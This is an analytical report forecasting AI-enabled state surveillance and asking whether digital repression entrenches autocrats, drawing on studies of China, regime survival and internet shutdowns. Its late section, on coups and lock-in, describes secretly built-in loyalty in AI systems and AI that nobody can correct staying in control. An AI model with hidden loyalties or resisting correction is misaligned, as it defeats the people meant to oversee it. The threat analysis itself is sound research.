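The threat reports prove that such systems exist but give no adoption rate. Anthropic calls its cases notable and novel rather than typical, and it sees only its own customers. Later discussion adds little independent evidence. A commentary by researchers at the Citizen Lab took every case it discussed from Anthropic, according to *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026). Outsiders learned of Mali's platform because its builder used an American service. Governments that start with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately, may never appear in a company's report.

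Language models give the invented country's government a second route to AI-enabled control. The guesses here are a 40% chance that it obtains monitoring software built on them by the end of 2028, a 70% chance that the software then works, and a 40% chance that officials then use it against opponents, which together give 11%. The 70% is higher than for cameras because the software needs no poles, cables or roadside power. Combined with the 3% for cameras alone, the total is about 14%, or a little less, because a government that takes one route is more likely to take the other. If the chance of obtaining the software is 60%, the total rises to about 19%. If it is 20%, the total falls to about 8%, which is still almost three times the figure for cameras alone.

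Wealth and military spending predict camera purchases partly because cameras are expensive, so they should matter less for software that one contractor can build. How a government treats its critics offline should matter as much as before. Klein told Axios that AI makes surveillance cheaper and more efficient for governments but doesn't change whom they target, and nearly all the state-aligned groups in Anthropic's cases pursued communities that their governments had long pursued.

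### Twenty real countries

The table gives the chance that each event happens between January 2027 and December 2028 and that published evidence confirms it by mid-2029. "Use" means that officials relied on AI surveillance to identify, track or select people because of protest, journalism or peaceful political activity. The ranges are this report's own estimates for a typical country in each group.

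| Group | Countries | Acquires more AI surveillance | Has a working system | Uses it against opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already using | China, India, Iran, Russia, Uganda | 90–99% | 95–99% | 85–97% |
| Likely | Mali, Myanmar, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia | 75–95% | 85–97% | 45–75% |
| Possible | Britain, Eritrea, Kenya, Nigeria, Philippines, Serbia | 50–95% | 45–95% | 10–40% |
| Unlikely | Denmark, Finland, Norway, Portugal, Sweden | 70–95% | 85–99% | 1–7% |

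China, Iran, India, Russia and Uganda already use AI-enabled control, and the evidence is strongest for China and Iran. Indian authorities have used face recognition to track down protesters, according to Feldstein, and Uganda's police admitted using their cameras after the 2020 protests. Russia is included because Feldstein named it in 2019 as a government exploiting AI for mass surveillance, and it has tightened its control of the internet since. Uganda is the least certain of the five because its next general election is not due before 2031.

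Governments in the **likely** group have tools and a record of punishing critics, but the link between the two is weaker than in the first group. Mali has its telephone platform, and Myanmar's army has the cameras in the capital. Pakistan bought an $18.5 million internet-monitoring system from the Canadian firm Sandvine, and Lahore installed 8,000 cameras in 2016. Saudi Arabia has several foreign suppliers, and Feldstein listed it beside China and Russia in 2019. It could easily belong in the first group.

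Adoption is **possible** in Kenya, Nigeria, Serbia, the Philippines, Eritrea and Britain. Kenya votes in 2027, and Nigeria is one of the hybrid regimes where Feldstein found surveillance practices that raise concerns about privacy or the rule of law. Serbia hired Huawei to cover every significant street in Belgrade. Feldstein's interviewees in the Philippines described Chinese equipment as mostly "security theater" meant to intimidate. Eritrea is very repressive but has little technical capacity. It would be in the bottom group for political use of cameras, and it moves up only because of language models. Britain is at the low end of this group because its courts, press and elections make political targeting risky for a government.

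The five governments rated **unlikely** have some of the lowest scores on the index of digital repression. They may well buy as much technology as the countries above them, so the table separates purchase from use.

The United States is missing because its estimate depends too much on the wording of the definition. *Stop the Chill* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that government agencies have increasingly used AI to monitor the social media accounts of protesters, students and journalists. Under the definition above, the probability of confirmed use by the end of 2028 is perhaps 70%. If the definition also required proof that officials meant to keep a party in power, the estimate would fall to a few percent, because such proof rarely surfaces in any country. Both definitions are defensible, but a comparison between countries has to use the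 same one for all of them.

### What should change the estimates

An election that passes without credible reports of AI being used against opponents should lower the forecast for that government. Suppose there is a 25% chance, the middle of Kenya's range, that its government uses AI against opponents by the end of 2028, and a 60% chance that, if it does, this happens around the 2027 vote. The chance of it happening around the election is then 15%, and the chance of it happening at another time is 10%. If the election passes with no credible report, the estimate should fall to 10/85, or about 12%. Investigations take time, so forecasters should wait several months before lowering it.

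More cases like Mali's would change the estimates most in the "possible" group. If the AI companies' reports for 2027 describe working systems in five or more previously unnamed governments that are neither rich nor technically strong, each estimate in the group should rise by about ten points. Evidence of a thriving trade in these systems would have a similar effect. *How Authoritarian States Are Building an International Market for Digital Surveillance* (Dergacheva, 2026) describes authoritarian states as sellers as well as users, and a list of their customers would be more useful than another list of products. A year of reports with no new governments would justify a smaller cut, perhaps five points, because governments can move to models that no company monitors.

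A change of government can move a country from one probability group to another. In early 2026 Hungary would have been in the "possible" group, because its police had gained the power to identify people at banned marches. After Orbán's defeat, its probability is nearer 5%. A coup in a country with a working surveillance network should raise the estimate by at least as much.

### How to score the forecast

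Anyone scoring the table can use the midpoint of each range in the last column: 91%, 60%, 25% and 4%. By mid-2029, two people should independently judge each case without looking at the forecasts. A case should count only if it is supported by an official admission, a court record, a technical investigation or two reports that rely on different sources. Articles about Anthropic's findings would together count as one source.

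If the probabilities are right, eight or nine of the 20 countries should show confirmed use, and the Brier score should be about 0.13. Giving every country the same 43% probability would score about 0.25. A tougher comparison is a rule that gives 90% to the five countries already using AI this way and 20% to the other 15, similar to forecasting shutdowns from a list of past offenders. That rule would score about 0.17, so sorting countries into four groups is worthwhile only if it scores lower.

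The ten countries in the middle groups are the main test of these estimates, because few people would get the others wrong. The estimates imply that about four of the ten will adopt AI-enabled control, but anything from one to seven would be unsurprising. Zero or nine adoptions would show that the estimates were badly off, while six would barely help distinguish them from estimates ten percentage points higher.

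## Do these tools keep rulers in power?

Digital tools probably help rulers prevent some protests, but there is little direct evidence that they lower a ruler's chance of losing power. Estimates range from no effect to a cut of about a third in a dictatorship's yearly risk of falling, and the smaller estimates look more likely. The most careful study covers local unrest in China, where no protest came close to removing the ruling party during the study period.

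### Weather, protest and police AI in China

Police tend to buy face recognition where people protest, so a simple comparison of Chinese cities would make the technology look like a cause of unrest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) used the weather to get around this problem. It is by the same team as the trade study and takes its counts of unrest from the same news database. The team found 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 in China's prefectures, the level of government below the province. Among about three million government contracts, they identified 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from face-recognition companies. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter.

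Weather helps because it affects whether people protest, and the police have no influence over it. The researchers used an algorithm to sort through 18 weather measurements, such as rain, thunder and wind speed, and find the combinations that best predicted unrest. They also let the effect of weather depend on whether unrest occurred elsewhere in China that day, since a clear sky matters little when nobody is planning to protest. This gave each prefecture a score for how favourable the conditions were to unrest in each quarter. They then fitted an equation of this form:

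unrest = *a* × (police AI bought so far) + *b* × (favourable weather) + *c* × (police AI × favourable weather) + controls

The coefficient *b* measures how strongly unrest responds to the weather in a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, and *c* measures how that response changes with one standard deviation more police AI. Beraja and colleagues estimated *b* at 0.918 (standard error 0.161) and *c* at -0.227 (standard error 0.115), so one standard deviation more police AI reduced the response by about a quarter, from 0.918 to 0.691. The estimate of *c* is only about twice its standard error, though it is somewhat larger after controlling for population. Where police had built up both face recognition and high-resolution cameras, the response fell by 0.569 from 0.911, or more than half. Cameras without the software made no difference.

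Well-run local governments might have both more AI and less unrest, so Beraja and colleagues repeated the test with AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools. They found a much smaller effect that could easily be due to chance (-0.044, standard error 0.030). This supports their case less than it seems to, because the gap between the two coefficients is 0.18, only about 1.5 times its own standard error if the two estimates are independent.

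The reduction of a quarter applies only to the extra unrest that favourable weather brings. In average weather, one standard deviation more police AI was associated with about 0.15 fewer events every three months in a typical prefecture, a reduction of about 6% from 2.4. With all the controls included, that difference is indistinguishable from zero. Prefectures with more of both face recognition and cameras had more unrest in average weather, probably because police bought the equipment where they expected trouble. The weather method avoids this problem. The study is good evidence that police AI reduces sudden surges of unrest, but much weaker evidence about its effect on the total amount.

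Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China's stability rests mainly on AI. But they found that police forces hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. Needing fewer officers could help a ruler stay in power, because the ruler would depend on the loyalty of fewer people, and protest counts would not measure this effect.

### Dictatorships that fell and dictatorships that lasted

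Frantz and colleagues studied the survival of 91 dictatorships that lasted more than a year. About 40% fell between 2000 and 2017, and the survivors had used substantially more digital repression on average than those that fell. The study's published ranking of 89 regimes illustrates the gap.

| Average digital repression | Regimes | Fell by 2017 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower half of the ranking | 44 | 26 | 59% |
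| Upper half of the ranking | 45 | 10 | 22% |

Part of this gap comes from timing. Each regime's average covers only its years in power. The regimes in Mexico, Ghana and Taiwan fell in 2000, before there was any social media to censor, so they could hardly have scored high. Without the 13 regimes that had fallen by 2003, the gap is still large, at 47% against 17%.

Regimes with high scores have also fallen. Tunisia's had the third-highest average in the ranking, behind North Korea and Turkmenistan, and protesters overthrew it in 2011. Three more of the top 20 have fallen since the period the data cover: Sudan's in 2019, and Bangladesh's and Syria's in 2024.

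Frantz and colleagues then estimated the yearly probability of collapse, which averaged 3.7%. A one-unit increase in digital repression, slightly more than a standard deviation, was associated with a probability about 1.3 percentage points lower. From the average, that would be a drop of about a third, to 2.4%.

The obvious objection is that strong states have the means for both digital repression and everything else that keeps a regime in power. The model adjusts for digital capacity, income per person, citizens' online activity and whether a party or a military officer led the regime, but not for a loyal army, a competent secret police or oil money. China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates all rank near the top for digital repression, but few people would attribute their stability mainly to it.

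To deal with this, Frantz and colleagues also compared each regime with itself over time, which removes any advantage that stays constant. The effect was then close to zero and not statistically significant. The difference between regimes was also no longer significant when they used two other standard methods. They call their results on survival mixed, which seems right.

Regimes fall too rarely for the near-zero result to rule out an effect. The data contain 41 collapses in 17 years. By a standard sample-size formula, a researcher comparing two equal groups of regimes would need about 170 collapses, or about 70 years of data at the recent pace, to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-third reduction in the yearly risk of collapse. Detecting a one-tenth reduction would require about 2,800 collapses.

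Protests are far more common, so the evidence on them is better. When a dictatorship increased its digital repression by one unit, its chance of having any protest the next year fell by between 4 and 6 percentage points, from a base of 58%. In Cambodia, for example, a fraudulent election in 2013 brought thousands of people onto the streets. The government temporarily blocked Facebook, closed internet cafés in one province and set up a unit to monitor the internet. Protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. But the government had also used brute force against the protesters, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to digital repression.

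*Modelling temporal dynamics* (2023), a study of 151 countries from 1990 to 2020, is consistent with this. In non-democracies, the spread of the internet was associated with more protests until 2010 but not afterwards, perhaps because governments had learned to control it. The spread of mobile phones was still associated with slightly more protests after 2010, so any such control was far from complete.

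Preventing protests keeps rulers in power only to the extent that protests would otherwise remove them. According to Frantz and colleagues, protests ended 23% of the dictatorships that fell between 2001 and 2017, up from 16% between 1946 and 2000. The share ended by coups fell from about a third to 9%. Elections ended about as many regimes as protests did, and many of those elections took place amid mass protest. Even a tool that prevented every protest would therefore have prevented at most half of these falls.

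Yoo and Moon (2025), in *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses*, note that insiders oust most authoritarian leaders. This is compatible with the figures from Frantz and colleagues, who count regimes rather than leaders, because a ruling party can remove its leader and stay in power. Rulers can also use digital tools to watch their own officials, but none of these studies measures whether this prevents coups.

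### One of 21 against five of 23

In the trade study, Beraja and colleagues divided 44 autocracies and weak democracies by how much surveillance AI each had imported from China during periods of high unrest. One of the 21 that imported more than the median became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the other 23. They suggest that imported surveillance, arms purchases and weaker electoral institutions may together entrench non-democratic regimes, but acknowledge that the sample is small.

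Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap like this one. If Chinese surveillance AI had no effect and the six changes fell at random among the 44 countries, the number that occurred in heavy importers would have the following probabilities:

| Heavy importers among the six | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1.4% | 10.0% | 26.3% | 33.4% | 21.5% | 6.6% | 0.8% |

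The actual number was one. The two-sided test adds up the probabilities of every outcome no more likely than the one observed, which here means zero, one, five and six. This gives a p-value of about 0.19. Chance would produce a gap at least this unlikely nearly one time in five, so the comparison is weak evidence of any effect. With only six changes, the p-value could have fallen below the usual 0.05 only if all six had been in the same group.

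Even with more data, the two groups may differ in other ways. The 44 countries range from weak democracies, some only a point or two on the Polity scale short of counting as consolidated, to closed autocracies far below that threshold. If closed autocracies import more cameras during unrest, the heavier importers would make fewer transitions even if the cameras had no effect.

A ruler who loses power to a general or another strongman also counts as no change in this comparison, so the outcome is narrower than whether the ruler survives in power.

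### Five governments that cut the internet or blocked platforms

Recent crises offer more vivid evidence, and it points both ways.

| Country | What the government did | What happened to the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | Cut most internet access for about five days in July 2024, during student protests | Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled to India on 5 August 2024. A tribunal in Dhaka sentenced her to death in her absence in November 2025 |
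| Nepal | Blocked 26 social media platforms in September 2025 | Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned within a week, and an interim government took over |
| Tanzania | Cut the internet for five days around the election of October 2025 | President Samia Suluhu Hassan won a new five-year term |
| Iran | Cut almost all connections from 8 January 2026, during nationwide protests | The government was still in power when service began to return. War reached the country at the end of February |
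| Uganda | Cut the internet for five days around the election of January 2026 | President Museveni won a seventh term |

Iran's shutdown was the most thorough of the five. Aceto, Persico and Pescapè (2026) reconstructed it from public measurements in *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown*. Local cuts began in Tehran and several other cities on 29 December. On 8 January traffic fell almost to nothing in little more than two hours. At first the authorities also cut the domestic network, which they had kept partly running during the November 2019 shutdown. Service showed signs of returning on 18 January but soon dropped again.

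The Iranian government outlasted protests accompanied by internet shutdowns in 2019 and 2022, which makes shutdowns look effective. Another disruption accompanied the military operations of late February 2026. Because war threatens a government in ways that a shutdown cannot address, what happened to Iran's leaders from then on is not evidence about whether cutting the internet protects a ruler from protest.

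Tanzania's government imposed eight internet shutdowns in 2025, and its forces cracked down on protesters during the election shutdown, according to ADF Magazine's *Internet Shutdowns Spread in Africa* (2026). President Hassan would very likely have won even with the internet on, because her main opponent, Tundu Lissu, was in prison on a treason charge and his party could not stand. The shutdown may have helped her contain the anger afterwards, but so did the police and the army.

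The same combination of blackout and lethal force failed in Bangladesh. The army's refusal to keep using force against the crowds probably mattered more than anything that happened online. Nepal differs from the other four cases because its government faced neither mass protests nor an election when it blocked social media. The block itself set off the uprising that put the ruler in danger.

Even if the five cases had been chosen at random, three survivors would be consistent with a true survival rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They weren't, and choosing different cases could change the rate. President Alyaksandr Lukashenko of Belarus has ruled since 1994 and reportedly disabled the internet during elections in 2020 and 2025, according to Schneier on Security's *How Governments Turn the Internet into a Weapon*. Sudan's government blocked social media during the protests that began in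 December 2018, and the army removed President Omar al-Bashir in April 2019.

A much longer list would still not settle the question, because rulers mostly cut the internet when they are already in danger. An example with invented numbers shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that of 1,000 country-years, 900 are calm and 100 bring a crisis. Rulers fall in 2% of calm years. In a crisis, they fall 25% of the time if they leave the internet on and 20% if they cut it, so a shutdown helps them. They cut it in 80 of the 100 crises and never in calm years.

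| | Country-years | Rulers who fall | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet cut | 80 | 16 | 20% |
| Internet left on | 920 | 23 | 2.5% |

In this example, shutdowns reduce a ruler's risk of falling by a fifth, but comparing the two rows makes them appear to multiply it by eight. A fair comparison would be between equally serious crises with and without a shutdown. But it can be hard to judge how serious a crisis is except by its outcome, and there are few serious crises in which a government could have cut the internet but didn't.

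Surveillance that a government installs years in advance probably looks better at keeping rulers in power than it is, because rich and well-organised autocracies can buy more of it and tend to last longer anyway.

*Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2022) describes a game-theoretic model in which governments decide how much to spend on preventing dissent based on how they expect their opponents to act, and opponents plan with that in mind. If prevention works, people may never try to organise a protest, so the success would not appear on a list of crises.

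### How large the effect could be

The evidence on protest can be used to roughly check the estimates of survival. Protests cause 23% of rulers' falls from power, or up to about 46% if every fall through an election also counts. If a tool reduces protests by some percentage, and falls caused by protest decline in proportion, then the total risk of falling declines by that percentage multiplied by the share of falls that protests cause.

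| Basis for the estimate | Cut in the yearly risk of falling |
|---|---|
| Each dictatorship compared with itself over time (Frantz and colleagues) | About 0% |
| Fewer years with protests (Frantz and colleagues) | 2–5% |
| Weaker response to protest-friendly weather, with police AI (Beraja and colleagues) | 6–12% |
| The same, with police AI and cameras (Beraja and colleagues) | 14–29% |
| Dictatorships compared with one another (Frantz and colleagues) | About 35% |

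Each of the five rows describes roughly one standard deviation more of the tool. The estimates from the Chinese study are generous because they treat a weaker response of protest to favourable weather as a fall in all protest. They also assume that police can deter the huge protests that topple governments as easily as small ones, which Bangladesh's experience gives reason to doubt. The last row probably includes much of the advantage that strong states have for other reasons.

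The evidence is therefore consistent with anything from no effect to a cut of about a third in a dictatorship's yearly risk of falling, which would take the average from 3.7% to 2.4%. A forecaster who needs a single number could reasonably use a cut of about a tenth, to 3.3%, though this is a judgement and no study has measured it directly. For sudden blocks on popular platforms, the range should include an increase in risk, since a block like Nepal's can lead to a ruler losing power. The size of the largest possible cut is the least certain part of the range for the years ahead, because the Chinese data end in 2020 and the data on dictatorships in 2017, and neither includes a system like Mali's, which can produce a dossier on anyone with a phone.

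## What do base rates imply for AI-driven entrenchment of power?

If history is any guide, AI will add a few years to most autocrats' rule but will not make it permanent. A dictatorship with the recent average risk of falling, 3.7% a year, has about an even chance of lasting at least 18 more years. Cutting that risk by a tenth, which is roughly what the evidence on digital tools supports, adds a little over two years. An even chance of lasting a thousand years would require cutting the risk by 98%. Some writers expect a cut that large, because AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose disobedience has so often brought rulers down.

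### How often autocracies fall

*New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) lists the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. A regime here is the set of written or unwritten rules that decide which group supplies the leaders and shapes policy. It ends when that group loses control, whether a democracy or another autocracy follows. Fifty-four regimes were still in power in 2010, so 226 had ended over 4,587 country-years, or about 4.9% a year. The median regime lasted 14 years, which implies almost the same rate.

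The rate at which regimes end depends heavily on who rules. About 2% of monarchies ended each year, though that figure is based on only 12 falls. For military regimes, in which officers can restrain one another, the rate was about 13%. Geddes and colleagues also distinguish personalist regimes, in which one man decides. The median duration of military and personalist regimes was eight years, equivalent to about 8% ending each year.

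Rulers fall more often than regimes do. When Islamic extremists killed Egypt's President Anwar Sadat in 1981, Hosni Mubarak, from the same inner circle, took over. Only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies also ended the regime, and fewer than a quarter brought democracy. A country can also stay autocratic while one regime replaces another, as Uganda did when General Idi Amin overthrew Milton Obote in 1971. Unbroken periods of autocracy had a median length of 23 or 28 years, depending on the dataset, about twice the median for a single regime. Anyone forecasting "entrenchment" therefore needs to specify whether they expect the ruler, his group or autocracy itself to last.

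Dictatorships seem to be lasting longer. Democracy Digest, citing Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, reports that the typical one lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and nearly 25 since, and links the change to digital technology. But the mix of regimes also changed. Military regimes, the most fragile kind, became much rarer from the 1980s on. If military regimes fell at 13% a year and all others at 4%, a drop in the military share from 30% to 5% would lower the average yearly risk of collapse from 6.7% to about 4.5% without any regime becoming more stable.

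*Are We On the Cusp of a Global Wave of Regime Change?*, by Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, covers more than 2,000 regimes, including democracies, since the French Revolution. Military coups almost disappeared in the 1860s but returned a decade later, so today's low rate may not last. Coups and foreign interventions ended roughly half of the regimes, and popular revolts only 5%, well below the 23% that Frantz and colleagues found for recent dictatorships. If the older pattern returned, tools for controlling crowds would protect rulers from only a small share of the threats they face.

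### How often countries turn more autocratic

V-Dem also dates periods in which countries become less democratic, using a method called Episodes of Regime Transformation. The method counts an episode when yearly changes of more than 0.01 on V-Dem's 0-to-1 index of electoral democracy add up to more than 0.1. Nord and colleagues report 105 episodes of autocratization (movement towards autocracy) in 75 countries over 25 years. With about 179 countries, that means an average of 2.3% of countries started an episode each year. The rate is somewhat higher if one excludes countries already in an episode, since they could not start one.

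*Varieties of Forecasts* (Morgan, Beger and Glynn, 2019) estimates a roughly 4% chance that a country drops at least one step on V-Dem's four-step scale of regime types over two years. The two rates are close but measure different events. A closed autocracy can become harsher without changing type, while a country near a cutoff can change type after a small decline.

Episodes also become visible late. Nord and colleagues identified ten new episodes with the data for 2025, with starting years ranging from 2012 for Croatia to 2023 for Kuwait and the United States. Someone who predicted in 2024 that these countries would decline would have been predicting something already under way.

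At the end of 2025, 44 countries were in an episode of autocratization, down from a record 50 in 2021. Twenty-eight of them were democracies when their episode began, and 15 of those (54%) had become autocracies. Nord and colleagues conclude that a democracy is more likely to break down than to survive once it starts to autocratize. The 54% is a shaky estimate, though. It leaves out democracies that stopped the decline, such as South Korea, which biases it upward. But eight of the 13 remaining democracies had begun their episodes only in 2024 or 2025, and some may still break down. Our World in Data (2022) compares several measures of democracy and judges the worldwide decline substantial but uncertain and limited.

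### How well models see it coming

The Political Instability Task Force, a group of mostly academic researchers funded by the CIA, tried to forecast crises two years ahead. It counted civil wars, mass killings by the state and "adverse regime changes", such as the collapse of a government's authority or a fall of six points on the Polity scale within three years. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, found 141 such episodes between 1955 and 2003. A new episode began in only 1.9% of country-years.

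They took 117 of these onsets and compared each with three countries in the same region that had stayed stable around that year. Four facts about each country from two years earlier were enough to tell most of the unstable countries from the stable ones: the type of regime, infant mortality, whether at least four neighbouring countries had major conflicts, and whether the state discriminated against a minority. Regime type mattered most. Partial democracies with bitter factional politics had by far the highest risk, and full autocracies had the lowest.

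Goldstone and colleagues then tested the model on 1995 to 2004, estimating its coefficients for each year only from earlier data.

| | Crisis began | No crisis | Share with a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth of estimated risk | 18 | 233 | 7.2% |
| Everyone else | 3 | 992 | 0.3% |

This two-way split has an AUC of 0.83, which is very good, but 93% of its warnings were false alarms over the two-year horizon. Compared with giving every country the base rate, forecasting 7.2% for the top fifth and 0.3% for the rest would have lowered the Brier score by only about 5%, from 0.0166 to 0.0158. The test also slightly favored the model. The researchers had chosen its four variables using data up to 2003, so only the coefficients were out of sample.

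Later work has not clearly done better. According to slides from Parus Analytics, a forecasting consultancy, the Task Force's two-year forecasts have an AUC of roughly 0.8. The Task Force collected about 2,700 variables, but only a few mattered. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, were about as accurate as the model.

Morgan and colleagues combined several models and report good accuracy in test forecasts of shifts to less democratic regime types. V-Dem published the project's risk estimates for each country for 2022 and 2023. Djuve's *Forecasting Regime Breakdown* describes monthly forecasts up to three years ahead, with separate models for coups, uprisings, self-coups (in which a sitting leader seizes extra powers) and liberalisation by the rulers themselves.

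These models are useful for the next few years, but they are based on past regimes, and the Task Force's four variables would not change on the day a ruler replaced his police with machines. Experts also misjudge timing. In their 2014 article, Geddes and colleagues described Syria's regime as falling while they wrote, but it lasted another ten years.

### From a yearly risk to a lifetime

If a regime has the same risk *h* of falling every year, its chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*, so small differences in *h* compound over decades.

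| Yearly risk | Where the figure comes from | Even chance of lasting | Lasts 50 years | Lasts 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | Military regimes, 1946–2010 | 5 years | 0.1% | About 0% |
| 5% | All autocracies, 1946–2010 | 13.5 years | 8% | 0.6% |
| 3.7% | Dictatorships, 2000–2017 | 18 years | 15% | 2% |
| 3.3% | The same, cut by a tenth | 21 years | 19% | 3% |
| 2.5% | The same, cut by a third | 27 years | 28% | 8% |
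| 0.5% | The same, cut by 86% | 138 years | 78% | 61% |
| 0.1% | The same, cut by 97% | 693 years | 95% | 90% |

If "permanent" means a 90% chance of lasting a century, a regime's yearly risk of losing power would have to be about 0.1%, some 35 times lower than the recent average. The largest effect in the studies of digital repression is a cut of about a third, and reaching 0.1% would take nine successive cuts of that size, or 34 if each were a tenth.

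The causes of collapse lead to the same conclusion. Protests, elections and coups ended about 55% of the dictatorships that fell between 2001 and 2017. If AI prevented all of these falls and changed nothing else, the yearly risk of collapse would drop from 3.7% to about 1.7%, and a regime would have a 50% chance of lasting 41 years. Some dictatorships have lasted that long without AI.

If each of the world's 92 autocracies has a 3.7% risk of losing power each year, about two would still be in power after 100 years even without any effect from AI. So the survival of one autocracy to 2126 would not by itself show that AI entrenches rulers.

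The table wrongly gives every regime the same annual risk. If half of a group of regimes have an annual risk of 13% and the other half 2%, the average risk in the first year is 7.5%. Twenty years later it is 2.9%, because most of the fragile regimes have fallen, although no regime has become safer. Old regimes are therefore more likely to survive than the average suggests, and part of what looks like entrenchment is the result of weak regimes falling.

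### Why history might be the wrong guide

Every regime in these counts needed many people to obey it. After President Zine Ben Ali of Tunisia fled the protests of 2011, officers and civilians who had supported him helped move the country towards democracy. Bangladesh's government fell once the army would no longer use force.

Even rulers who survive often have to make concessions to gain time. *Institutional Characteristics and Regime Survival* (Nygård and Knutsen, 2015) describes how Mobutu Sese Seko, the ruler of Zaire, faced unrest and army mutinies in 1991. He legalised other parties and promised free elections, and took much of this back only after he had regained the army's support. A ruler with an army of machines might never have promised elections.

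In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published in 2025 by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that anyone who wants to seize power has always needed many others to fight, administer and let it happen. In their view, this has been a check on power in democracies and dictatorships alike, and AI that can do those people's work would remove it. They worry that governments or companies could openly build AI systems that obey one leader, that insiders could secretly build such loyalty into systems that appear to serve everyone, and that a small group could have sole access to the most capable AI for planning, hacking and designing weapons.

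Because a coup ends a regime, AI that makes coups easier would at first raise a sitting autocrat's yearly risk of losing power. Only the last group to seize power would face a lower risk. Someone who extrapolated from a burst of AI-enabled coups would conclude that regimes were becoming less durable, even though they would soon become much more durable.

The economist Bryan Caplan argued earlier, in his 2008 essay *The Totalitarian Threat*, that succession is a weakness of totalitarian regimes. Nazi rule ended through defeat in war, but the Soviet and Chinese systems loosened after Stalin and Mao died and less committed successors took over. Caplan thought technology might remove this weakness, for example by greatly extending a leader's life. Djuve and colleagues give a similar example from Spain, where the regime changed from within after Franco's death. Sadat's Egypt is a counterexample,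 and most leadership changes leave the regime in place, so solving succession would not be enough by itself to entrench one.

Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman go furthest, in *AGI and Lock-in*, from 2022. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any mental work a person can. Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. Software can store a detailed set of goals exactly and correct copying errors, so the goals need not drift as they do when one generation of officials teaches the next.
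2. AI systems with those goals can interpret them in new situations and check their interpretation against unaltered earlier copies.
3. Enough such systems could staff an army, a police force and an administration, none of which would age, defect or lose faith.
4. If no outside power were strong enough to interfere, an institution built this way could last for millions of years.

They argue that this would be possible, not that it is likely. The first three steps concern threats from inside the institution, while the fourth is an important assumption about the rest of the world. Suppose that a tenth of today's falls come from abroad (an invented share) and that AI eliminates all the others. The yearly risk would be 0.37%, and the regime would have an even chance of lasting 187 years. That would be a catastrophe for the people living under it, but it is far less than a million years.

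### What could still bring such a ruler down

Elite splits are the most familiar danger. Goldstone and colleagues argue that a united and competent regime can defeat any insurgency, and that rebels win when elite divisions paralyse the state. Replacing soldiers with AI shrinks the group that can turn on a ruler, but people still have to train, update and house the systems, and each of them has more power than a general used to have. If a ruler held every password himself, his illness or death would become the problem that Caplan described.

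Geddes and colleagues found that 69% of personalist rulers went into exile, were imprisoned or were killed after losing power, compared with 37% of rulers in dominant-party regimes. Personalist rulers therefore have the strongest motive to automate their security forces. But automation would remove whatever leverage their colleagues have left, so those colleagues may have good reason to stop them before it is finished. The transition may therefore be the dangerous period for a personalist ruler.

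War is harder for AI to rule out, because rivals will have AI too. Caplan gave some of the few explicit probabilities on this subject. He estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and then last a thousand more. His estimate was 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and 25% if it fell to one. These are one economist's guesses, made many years before modern AI, but the 250-fold difference between the last two comes entirely from whether outside rivals exist.

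Djuve and colleagues find that economic failure raises the risk of regime breakdown in the historical data. One reason is that rulers run out of money to pay their supporters. AI could weaken this link, since machines need no salary and a ruler with an automated economy would depend less on his subjects' labour and taxes. But he would still need chips, electricity and spare parts. If he imports his chips, his suppliers could put pressure on him by refusing to sell, although this would work slowly if the equipment already in place keeps running.

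The AI systems a ruler relies on may fail. If 10,000 officers receive a badly designed order, each makes a separate decision and some will notice that something is wrong, but a faulty update to one AI system can produce the same mistake everywhere at once. A ruler would also have trouble knowing whether his systems would obey him, because the techniques for secretly making a system loyal to him would work just as well for someone else. However, a system that nobody can correct might remain in control after the ruler is gone, which would be a different kind of entrenchment.

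These replies show that lock-in needs several things to go right for the ruler at the same time and for a long time, but they don't show that it is impossible.

### Putting the two views together

A forecaster who is unsure which view is right can give each a weight and average the results. Suppose a regime's annual risk of falling is 3.3% on the historical view and 0.1% on the lock-in view.

The weight on lock-in for a particular country depends on several things, and the numbers here are guesses:

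- There is a 60% chance that, within the next few decades, AI can do the work of most soldiers, police and officials.
- There is a 20% chance that the regime is still in power then and gets such a workforce under its own control.
- There is a 40% chance that the arrangement withstands rivals, crises and its own faults.

Multiplying them gives a weight of about 5%. For a government that builds its own advanced AI, the second figure might be 85%, which raises the weight to about 20%. The table shows how a regime's chance of surviving depends on the weight.

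| Weight on lock-in | 20 years | 50 years | 100 years | 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51% | 19% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 52% | 19% | 4% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 53% | 23% | 8% | 4% |
| 20% | 60% | 34% | 21% | 16% |

Over 20 years, even a 20% weight on lock-in moves the forecast by only nine points, so two people who disagree strongly about AI can make almost the same prediction. Over 200 years, the historical view contributes almost nothing, and the forecast is the weight on lock-in, reduced slightly for the chance that a locked-in regime falls anyway. Estimating the historical rates more carefully will therefore not improve the 200-year forecast.

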